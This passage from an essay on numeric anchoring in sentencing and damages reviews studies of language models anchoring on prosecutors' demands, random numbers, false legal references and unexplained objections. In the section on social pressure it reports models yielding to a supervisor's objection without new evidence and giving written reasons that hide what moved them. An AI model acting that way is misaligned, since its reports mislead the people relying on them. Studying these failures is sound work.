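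Collins's argument is weaker for a prosecutor's demand. A prosecutor wants a particular result, nobody gives the judge an accuracy rate for prosecutors, and the judge never finds out what the right sentence was, so the judge can't learn how much weight demands deserve. Inference also can't explain why dice rolls influenced lawyers. In the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, irrelevant anchors had about two thirds of the average effect of figures from the parties when researchers compared high anchors with low ones. The comparison is crude, but it makes it unlikely that judges follow real demands only for the information they contain.

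### What the law adds

A figure can have legal authority without any value as evidence. If a statute sets a minimum of 60 months, a judge who thinks 24 months would be right must still impose 60. Conversely, the rules of evidence can exclude a settlement offer that reveals a lot about a claim. The formula covers only evidential value, so an anchoring index for a court file needs a second benchmark for how far the law required the court to move.

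| Figure | Usual legal standing |
|---|---|
| Prosecutor's demand | A proposal that usually doesn't bind the court |
| Recommendation in a Chinese plea case | The court should generally adopt it |
| Guideline range | Varies; US federal judges must consider it but may depart from it |
| Award in a comparable case | Varies; English judges use such awards, while American jurors rarely hear them |
| Plaintiff's demand | Argument, not evidence; in many courts also an upper limit |
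| Last year's budget | Usually none, unless it carries over when no new budget passes |

The German law students in the manslaughter experiment gave a weight of 0.29 to the prosecution's demand and 0.37 to the defence's, which left about a third for their own reading of the file. These weights would be roughly right if the two lawyers and the student were equally reliable, and a student may reasonably assume that practising lawyers are at least as reliable. An experienced judge would find it harder to justify giving two thirds of the weight to two people who are each arguing for a result.

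In Chinese plea cases, the law can require an anchoring index of 1. The court can depart from the recommended sentence if, for example, the defendant pleaded guilty against their will or the recommendation is clearly improper. Suppose a judge would have chosen 24 months and considers anything from 18 to 30 acceptable. The judge should impose 20 months if the procuratorate recommends 20, and 30 if it recommends 30. If the procuratorate recommends 42 and refuses to change it, the judge should disregard the recommendation. One reason for the rule is that the defendant accepted punishment partly because of the recommended term, and a longer sentence would undermine the agreement.

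The people who write sentencing guidelines never see the case file, so their errors are largely independent of the judge's. A guideline range can therefore deserve more weight than an equally accurate demand from a prosecutor. But a judge who has applied the guidelines for years has already absorbed them into their own estimate, so moving towards the range again would count it twice.

The US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Federal judges must still calculate the recommended range and consider it, but under *Nelson v. United States* (2009) they may not presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. They therefore have to consider a number without giving it automatic weight, which the dice experiment suggests is difficult.

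American judges routinely tell jurors that what lawyers say is not evidence. A plaintiff's demand may still be informative, because the lawyer knows what similar claims usually settle for. However, some lawyers inflate their demands much more than others. If jurors learned to halve every demand, they would correct for the average inflation but conclude that a plaintiff who asked for the right amount deserved only half of it.

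Last year's budget is often good evidence, because a library that ran on $10 million probably needs something close to that again. It becomes less reliable as needs change. A planner who gives weight to both last year's budget and this year's request is also likely to count mostly the same number twice, since the department may have calculated its request by adding a few per cent to last year's figure.

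### Earlier awards and equal treatment

Legal scholar Hillel Bavli has argued for showing jurors awards from comparable cases. The main objection is that no two cases are quite the same, so these awards could pull a jury towards the wrong amount. *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering and Punitive Damages* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) reports a randomised experiment that tested this. Bavli and Mozer concluded that the information made awards much less scattered and that any bias it introduced was small by comparison.

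An invented example shows why a slightly wrong reference can still help. The right award for an injury is $200,000, and different juries' awards scatter around it with a standard deviation of $60,000. Comparable cases average $220,000. If every jury moves halfway towards that figure, the average award rises to $210,000, but the standard deviation falls to $30,000. The typical error, which combines this scatter with the $10,000 error in the average, drops from $60,000 to about $32,000. If the comparable cases were much worse matches and averaged $320,000, the typical error would be about $67,000, which is larger than with no reference. Whoever chooses the comparable cases therefore strongly influences the result.

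Several comparable awards should carry more weight than a single award. If a single award is typically wrong by $80,000 and a juror's own estimate by $60,000, the formula gives the award a weight of 0.36. The average of four awards with independent errors is typically wrong by $40,000 and gets a weight of 0.69. If all four awards followed inflated demands, their errors would not be independent, and their average would be inflated too.

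Equal treatment provides a further reason to follow earlier awards, even when they reveal nothing about the right amount. Two people with the same broken leg should receive similar sums. Suppose that $c$ is the court's best estimate of the right award, $p$ is what an earlier plaintiff received for the same injury, and $k$ is the importance of equal treatment relative to accuracy. The court then wants the award $x$ that minimises $(x-c)^2 + k(x-p)^2$, which is

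$$x = \frac{c + kp}{1 + k}$$

If $c$ is $200,000, $p$ is $300,000 and $k$ is 0.5, the award is about $233,000, a third of the way from $c$ to the earlier award, $p$.

A drawback of this argument is that a mistake in the first award carries over to later ones. If the first jury followed an inflated demand, later plaintiffs gain from a demand that their own juries never heard. The argument also doesn't apply to demands themselves. A court that rejects a demand for $5 million doesn't treat anyone unequally, since no earlier plaintiff received that sum just for demanding it.

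### Testing whether models weigh the source

The formula predicts that a model should ignore a number known to be random, and should follow a reliable source only when its own answer is uncertain. Jhang tested six model configurations on 50 factual questions, with the same numbers coming from either a random-number generator or a reliable source. Each number was one and a half times the true answer or two thirds of it.

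The table gives the average logarithmic anchoring indices when the model answered with a single number. Source selectivity is the difference between them, though the figures don't always match exactly because of rounding and missing answers.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Source selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) |
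| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning (Google) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.85 to 0.04) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly responded to the random numbers but moved almost halfway to the same numbers when they came from a reliable source. An anchored lawyer fails to make roughly this distinction. The figures for the two open models are too imprecise to support any conclusion, including the 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, whose interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2.

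None of these selectivity results comes from a confirmatory test. Jhang preregistered one but dropped it for every model after preliminary runs, in some cases because the models could already answer too many of the questions. The results also depended on the response format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, selectivity was positive for all six configurations, and it rose from −0.03 to 0.17 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning.

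Both models probably abandoned some correct answers for the reliable source's figure, which was badly wrong. In the preliminary runs, 80% of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates without an anchor and 70% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's met Jhang's criterion for knowing the answer. If the models had ignored the source whenever they knew the answer and copied it otherwise, their indices would have been about 0.2 and 0.3, but they were 0.43 and 0.49. This comparison is rough because the preliminary runs used different questions. An average index near one half doesn't mean that a model compromised on each question, because copying the source half the time and ignoring it otherwise gives the same average.

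Choosing a criminal sentence is more like making a personal decision than recalling the length of a river, because there is no fact to remember. Jhang also gave the models 32 everyday choices, such as whether to buy an insurance add-on, and asked how likely it was that one option was better for the person concerned. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended that option instead of the alternative, the rating rose by 50 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Randomly labelling an option as the current arrangement or the default changed the average by less than four points. All six configurations therefore gave far more weight to informed advice than to arbitrary labels. But the adviser had no stake in the decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would discount a prosecutor's advice.

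*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that the other part of the formula, the model's own uncertainty, had a large effect. The median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120b was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Telling the model which psychological effect the experiment tested did not reduce the index. The study first described the behaviour as mechanical, but now gives equal weight to the view that it was rational for the model to rely on the anchor, since it had no other information about an invented quantity.

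That defence works only for a number that might be informative. A random number carries no information about an invented quantity, even when the model has nothing else to go on, so the right weight remains 0. Criminal cases fall between the study's two extremes because the file contains many relevant facts but no answer to recall. The index for a sentencing demand could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

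A model also has to judge its own uncertainty correctly. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that anchoring falls as a model's confidence rises, whether or not the model is right. A model that is confidently wrong about a sentence would therefore tend to ignore a guideline that could correct it.

AnchorBench, a set of tests by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. According to Jhang, it does so for several ways a number can enter a prompt. That is useful for court files, where the same figure may appear in a formal demand, a witness's remark or a document number.

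### Authority and pressure

A model may follow an official source because the source is usually right, or only because it looks official. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, studied this with multiple-choice questions, including 1,127 about how European Union laws amend, repeal or extend each other. The researchers altered the legal texts supplied with questions, for example by changing when a rule took effect or where it applied. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

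The models tended to rely on false legal references that looked authoritative, even when these conflicted with what they had learned in training. Larger models were more prone to this. The tests used open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the leading systems of late 2026, and didn't ask for amounts of money or prison terms. But the weakness matters for figures that count only because the law sets them. If a legislature has repealed a cap on damages, the cap should have no legal effect on an award, but a model that misses the repeal could apply it to every claim.

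Some of this trust is reasonable. A model with no access to official records can't check an effective date, and a person who receives a statute from a court would normally assume it is genuine. But the conflict with the model's knowledge should at least have reduced its trust.

Pressure differs from authority because it can change an answer without giving any reason to think the answer was wrong. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, separated the two in an auditing task. Models played a senior associate estimating how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid customer debts. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. Half the files contained only management's explanation for the gap, and the others added three supporting documents.

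After the model gave its estimate, it received a message that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted it reconsidered. The message included no argument, document or alternative figure. The objector was the engagement partner who supervised the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The control was a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate.

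The table shows results for seven of the twelve model settings, as percentages of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. The second column is the average shift towards management's figure when the file included the documents. The remaining columns show how much further the estimate moved, in either direction, after an objection than after the neutral request. The CFO's column is calculated from the published differences.

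| Model | Documents | Partner's objection | Outside reviewer's objection | CFO's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | 32 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 24 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 58 | 67 | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 46 | 22 | 30 | −6 |

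GPT-6 Astra came closest to responding only to evidence. Gemma 4 changed its figure at least as much after an unexplained objection from the partner as after three documents. The partner's objection had a statistically significant effect in nine of the twelve settings, and the equal colleague's in seven.

The models were much more careful with the CFO, who would benefit from a lower estimate. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, though Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials. Gemma with reasoning raised its estimate every time the CFO called it too low. Gemma's response is more defensible than it looks, because a claim against the speaker's interest is usually better evidence than one that serves it. Similarly, a judge could give extra weight to a prosecutor's request for a short sentence.

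Wang measures the models against auditing standards, under which an auditor should change an estimate only for new evidence. The formula also allows a change when an equally reliable colleague who has read the same file disagrees, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt the estimate even without an argument. Some of the models' changes could therefore be learning. But that doesn't easily explain why the GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates almost only when somebody called them too low, since a colleague who calls an estimate too high should be equally informative. Their responses seem to combine the objection with a preference for caution. Auditors share that preference, but it would be hard to justify in sentencing if the cautious answer were always a longer term.

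The models revised their estimates less when the partner mentioned a possible promotion or the CFO mentioned a possible job than after a message of similar length without an offer. Their responses also described the offer as a threat to the models' independence. An obvious attempt at influence may therefore be less dangerous than a routine comment from a supervisor.

Researchers could better separate learning from pressure by varying whether the person objecting had read the file. A model that learns from disagreement should change its figure less when that person hasn't read the file, while a model that gives way to pressure would change it just as much. The same test would work for a sentencing tool, with a senior judge objecting that a recommendation is too lenient.

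The models' written reasons would often not show why an estimate had changed. Wang found that models usually justified a revised estimate by working it out again from the case materials, and mentioned the person who had objected in only a minority of cases.

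## Why models are anchored and what reduces it

Nobody appears to have tested ways to reduce anchoring when language models recommend prison terms or damages. Research on why models anchor and how to reduce it mostly uses general estimation questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died. It is unknown whether the results carry over to sentences and awards. They may not, because *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that biases researchers have reduced in one context often return in another.

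Anchoring has persisted as models have improved. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, describes a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, suggesting that such errors might disappear in better models. However, Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from Play the Future, a game about predicting things like share prices and temperatures. Every prompt contained a background fact, and some also contained a low or a high hint. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions. In a newer test, Kraishan found anchoring in all seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

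### Confidence counts for more than accuracy

Owusu and Feldman looked for a way to predict when a number will move a model's answer. They gave six small Llama and Qwen models 50 factual questions with nine possible answers each, and put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before the question. They defined a model's confidence as the probability of its favourite answer without that sentence. To measure the effect of the number, they used the total variation distance,

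$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} |P_i - Q_i|$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ without the number and $Q_i$ is its probability with it. A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability moved from some answers to others.

More confident models moved less, with a distance about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence, so the slot machine should move a model that is sure Gandhi died at 70 about as much as one that is equally sure of the right answer, 78. The main findings held when the researchers expanded the test to 99 questions.

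A simple calculation suggests why accuracy might not matter. Suppose that a number in the prompt triples the odds of the answer closest to it. If the model initially gives nine answers equal probability, the closest answer's probability rises from 11% to 27%. If the model initially gives 92% to a different answer and 1% to each of the rest, the closest answer's probability rises only from 1% to 3%. That increase is about eight times smaller, whether or not the model's preferred answer is correct. Real models may not work this way, but the example shows that a model could resist an anchor without being accurate.

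This predicts stronger anchoring for sentences and awards than for known facts. Gandhi's age at death may appear many times in a model's training data, but no text contains the correct sentence for a new burglary. If the model's probabilities are spread over many prison terms, a demand should shift its answer more easily. The prediction is untested, and one result doesn't fit it well. The decision model Jev's confidence in its shoplifting sentences was very low, yet the dice moved them by only nine days.

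Lou and Sun's results complicate this. Without a hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave exactly the same number in all 30 runs, which looks like confidence, but hints still moved their answers a long way. The models may have been copying a background fact from the question. In a question about the weather in Ottawa, that fact was a temperature of 68°F the previous Sunday, and GPT-4 apparently answered 68 every time. Widely scattered sentences from repeated runs of a case without the demand are therefore a warning, but a model that gives the same sentence every time may still be anchored by a demand.

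Owusu and Feldman also found that high numbers changed the answers more than low ones, which would favour the prosecution in court. In the models trained to follow instructions, high numbers raised the average answer on 78% to 86% of questions. Low numbers reduced it on only 50% to 64%, and the lower end of that range is not much better than chance.

The asymmetry may not be general. The two numbers weren't always equally far from the truth. For Gandhi's age they were 64 and 79, so the high number was almost right. In a later study by Owusu and colleagues, the instruction-trained Llama model moved further towards low numbers (6.3% of the range of answers) than towards high ones (2.3%), although the other three models moved further towards high ones. The German law students in the manslaughter experiment also gave the defence's low demand at least as much weight as the prosecution's high one.

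### Looking inside the models

To find out which parts of a prompt shift a model's answer, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into an opening scene, a comparative question, a request for an estimate and the anchor itself. He ran all 16 combinations of including or omitting each part. He measured the anchor's contribution as the average change in an answer's log-probability when he added the anchor to combinations of the other parts. Most of the six small models gave higher estimates after a high anchor, but the high anchor didn't always contribute more to the probabilities than the low one did. One difficulty is that some combinations make little sense, such as a comparative question with no number to compare.

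To look at the internal calculations, Huang and colleagues used a method called activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten questions from their SynAnchors dataset. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer produces an internal state (a list of numbers) for every word. The researchers ran each prompt normally and saved these states. They ran it again with random noise added to the important words, which distorted the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but put back one saved state, and measured how much closer the answer came to the original:

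$$\Delta D = D(P_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noisy}}) - D(P_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the noise produces a divergence of 2 and restoring one state reduces it to 0.5, that state scores 1.5.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered to the answer only in states before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the words naming the quantity to be estimated. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had hardly any effect. This is some evidence against the idea that models give anchored estimates to stay consistent with that answer, though the explanation remains plausible for people.

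The method is limited because a word can affect an answer without pulling the answer towards it. Huang and colleagues did not swap states between a run with a high anchor and a run with a low anchor, which would have isolated the effect of the number's size. They also tested only one model, and only on questions where they had already found anchoring.

Owusu and colleagues came closer to such a swap. They compared prompts containing a number with prompts in which X's replaced it, using 100 multiple-choice questions and four Llama and Qwen models. For each prompt, they calculated the lead of the correct answer over the answer that matched the anchor:

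$$m = \text{score}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{score}(\text{anchor})$$

An anchor reduces this lead. The researchers ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each seemed to contribute to the reduction. They then kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the run without a number and replaced everything else with states from the anchored run. If $m_0$ is the lead without the number, $m_A$ the lead with it and $m_C$ the lead in the mixed run, the share of the lost lead that these connections recover is

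$$f = \frac{m_C - m_A}{m_0 - m_A}$$

Suppose an anchor reduces the lead from 5 to 1, and keeping 5% of the connections brings it back to 4.6. Those connections recover 3.6 of the 4 lost points, or 90%.

Small sets of connections recovered most of the lead in all four models. Connections also worked better than individual components, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a few faulty components. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a set chosen with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. A single fix might therefore reduce the influence of both low and high demands.

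These connections were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in middle and later layers in Qwen, so the early location that Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model doesn't hold for every model. Training can also change which connections matter. In the original Qwen model, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the lead lost to low anchors, but a set chosen from its instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. Developers who disabled certain connections would have to check the fix again after each round of training.

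Nobody knows whether such a fix would also stop a model from using numbers it should use. Owusu and colleagues tested only slot-machine numbers, and a statutory minimum or an earlier award might pass through the same connections. The number of multiple-choice options also matters. The instruction-trained Qwen model's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

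### Instructions that tell a model to think or to ignore the number

Lou and Sun tested four prompt instructions on twelve questions in which the hint was a prediction by a named player. The instructions asked the model to reason step by step, state general principles before answering, ignore the hint, or reflect on its answer and correct it. The table shows the average anchoring index over the twelve questions, calculated from the published differences between answers under the two hints.

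| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions reduced the index noticeably. The high values aren't all bias, since a player's prediction might be informative. But the instruction to ignore the hint should have brought the index close to 0 however informative the hint was. It may have failed partly because it described the hint as an expert's answer, which gave the model a reason to trust the hint.

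A related test by Jhang suggests that newer models respond to such instructions, but not reliably. Jhang told the models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set this aside and estimate how likely that outcome had been from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities on average than when they had not been told the outcome. The cause is unclear, but they may have overcorrected. If the same happened with a prosecutor's demand, telling a model to ignore a high demand could produce a shorter sentence than leaving the demand out.

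### Hints from both sides

Lou and Sun also gave GPT-4 the low and high hints together. This reduced anchoring on the eight questions where its answer without hints lay between the two. On one of them, GPT-4 answered 3,078 without hints, about 2,695 with only the low hint, about 3,738 with only the high hint, and 3,078 with both.

On the other four questions, both hints pulled the answer in the same direction, and combining them didn't help. On one of them, GPT-4 answered 6 without hints, 9 with one hint, 11.7 with the other, and 10 with both. In all four cases, the answer with both hints was close to the midpoint of the two single-hint answers, so using both seems to do no better than averaging those answers.

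In court, each side chooses the number it asks for. If a model behaves like the German law students, whose sentences followed the average of the two demands, a prosecutor can raise the sentence by asking for more unless the defence asks for correspondingly less. The defence cannot ask for less than zero, while a prosecutor often has room to ask for more.

### Background facts, extra training and independent criteria

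Huang and colleagues tested remedies on two small models using all 100 SynAnchors questions. For items that included a comparative question, they counted anchoring as clear if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For items that included an irrelevant number, they required a statistically significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B: questions with clear anchoring | Qwen2.5-7B: questions with clear anchoring |
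|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add a background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Reconsider the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Extra training on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Set independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The added facts may have backfired with Llama because they introduced new numbers. A question about plastic packaging in British homes, for example, came with the fact that Britain has 27.8 million households, which is useful for working out an answer but could also act as another anchor. Sentencing statistics added to a criminal file might have the same effect.

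Extra training may have worked better than the table shows. The researchers retrained each model on some of the questions and tested it on the rest, but their totals also include the original model's results on the training questions, which makes any improvement look smaller than it was.

The most successful remedy was to ask the model how it would judge the question if nobody had supplied a reference value. The model wrote down its own criteria and then answered again. On the comparative questions, this reduced the average index from 0.39 to 0.31 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 for Qwen. The improvement probably didn't come from answering a second time, since just asking the models to reconsider increased the share of questions with clear anchoring. But the criteria did not help when the numbers were irrelevant. In those cases, that share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50%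 for Qwen.

### Whether reasoning helps

Lou and Sun conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce anchoring and that stronger models are more consistently anchored. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a test of eleven models. Larger models were less prone to anchoring than small ones, and the two reasoning models did best. DeepSeek-R1 showed clear anchoring on 25% of questions and Qwen3 on 22%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 61% for the smallest model.

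Studies disagree about whether stronger models are more prone to anchoring largely because they measure it differently. Lou and Sun checked whether answers moved in the direction of the hint and whether the difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 and GPT-4o give less varied answers than GPT-3.5, so even a small shift is easy to detect. But on 29 of the 42 questions whose hints were relevant facts, GPT-3.5's average answer shifted further in the direction of the hint than GPT-4o's did. The sizes of the shifts are therefore compatible with the finding that stronger models are less prone to anchoring.

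A general request to think carefully failed in both studies, so they also agree more about instructions than their conclusions suggest. They differ on reasoning directed at the problem itself. Setting independent criteria helped with comparative questions in one study, but the fairly similar instruction to state principles first failed in the other. The source of the number may explain the difference, since a named player's prediction is more worth keeping on reflection than a number that merely appeared in a question.

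Comparing reasoning models with other models can't settle whether reasoning reduces anchoring, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-4o did slightly better on irrelevant numbers, with clear anchoring on 13% of questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-R1. A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, as Kraishan did with GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

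This test used five anchoring questions from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, which includes the marketing budget item, so it is also the closest evidence for budget decisions. Across all models, the anchor moved the answer by an average of 16% of the scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift in any model. Kraishan treats the anchors as irrelevant, but the models could have taken anchors such as the 87% in the marketing item for proposals. If they did, there was no reason to expect more reasoning to remove the anchors' influence.

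The models also didn't reason for very long. At the highest setting, Claude used an average of 620 of the 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments) available to it. GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning, and reasoning models have shown weaker anchoring in price negotiations. But courts don't yet have good reason to assume that a reasoning model won't be anchored by a prosecutor's demand.

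Kraishan had slightly more success with an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about a tenth on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had a mild effect. The two results may be compatible, because a model that has already rejected a number probably won't mention it again.

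### Asking for several estimates

In Jhang's main experiment, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another. Later experiments on probability problems help explain why the method is unreliable. Asking models to attach weights increased their average error by two to four percentage points, but using those weights instead of a simple average changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the request affects accuracy mainly by changing the estimates themselves.

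Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's error. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave a single answer, 19.3 when it gave five estimates in any order, and 7.3 when it gave a single answer followed by five estimates in ascending order. The pilot measured accuracy, not anchoring, so it doesn't show which wording would best protect a sentencing recommendation from anchoring.

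Five estimates in one response aren't independent, because the model writes each one after reading those before it. Using separate conversations avoids this, but a demand that appears in every prompt still pulls each estimate toward it.

### Checks a user can run

Removing the number before asking the model is the most reliable way to keep it from affecting the answer. Jhang mentions work by Christian and Mazor that also distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. In a court file, the user has to remove the demand from summaries and closing speeches as well as from the formal request. Indirect references can remain, such as a prosecutor's remark that the defendant should stay in prison until his daughter finishes school.

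Removing a number that came from dice loses no useful information, but removing an informed demand can. In the earlier example, taking the demand into account reduced the judge's typical error from 6 months to 4.8. A model whose estimate is as accurate as that judge's would lose this improvement if the demand were removed. A number the court must legally follow, such as a statutory minimum, has to be added back before the final decision.

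A second check is to rerun the case with the number raised and lowered. Suppose a prosecutor asks for 42 months, and the user also tries 30 and 54. If the average recommendation is 26 months in the low version and 33 in the high one, the anchoring index is 7/24, or 0.29. With 20 runs of each version and a standard deviation of 4 months, the margin of error on the index is about 0.1 either way.

This check discards no information, because the user still has the recommendation based on the real demand. It requires extra runs, and the user has to change the number everywhere it appears. But the index doesn't show whether the model is wrong. An index of 0.29 would be reasonable if the number came from a fairly reliable prosecutor and far too high if it came from a roll of the dice. If the number is a binding minimum, the user learns very little from the check, because the sentence should change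 when the law does.

The user can also ask for an estimate first and disclose the demand afterwards. This gives one recommendation based on the facts and another that considers the demand, and the difference shows how far the demand moved the model. The user should save the first answer and, given the T-shirt experiment, avoid asking whether the model is sure.

When the demand is informative, this order lets the user draw on it without leaving the model to decide how much it should count. The user can combine the model's blind estimate with the corrected demand, as the judge in the earlier example did. But the user then has to choose the demand's weight, and nobody has measured how accurate prosecutors' demands are. The model's second answer may also stay too close to its first, which would understate how informative the demand is.

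These checks follow from how the experiments work, but nobody appears to have compared them on real case files. They may be unnecessary for plainly random numbers, which hardly moved the newest models in Jhang's source test, but demands are harder to dismiss because they look like evidence.

### When people rely on the model's figure

A judge who reads a model's recommendation sees another suggested number. No published experiment appears to have tested whether different figures from a language model change the sentences or awards that judges set. The nearest evidence is mixed. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, a program's wrong predictions misled online workers, but risk scores have had at most modest effects on American judges. A recommended sentence could have a stronger effect than a risk score because it is already in months, like the sentence the judge must set.

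If the model has seen the prosecutor's demand, that demand can influence the sentence both directly and through the model's recommendation. Suppose a judge gives the demand a weight of 0.3 and the model's recommendation a weight of 0.4, and the model has an anchoring index of 0.4. When the prosecutor asks for ten more months, the sentence rises by 3 months directly. The model's recommendation rises by 4 months, which adds another 1.6 months to the sentence. The judge may treat the recommendation as an independent second opinion, although it partly reflects the prosecutor's demand. The German judges were in a similar position when they heard defence requests that had already moved towards the prosecution's demand.

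If the model had never seen the demand, the sentence would rise by only 3 months. A judge therefore needs to know which numbers were in the prompt. The model's written reasons may not show this, as happened when Claude explained its new T-shirt price.
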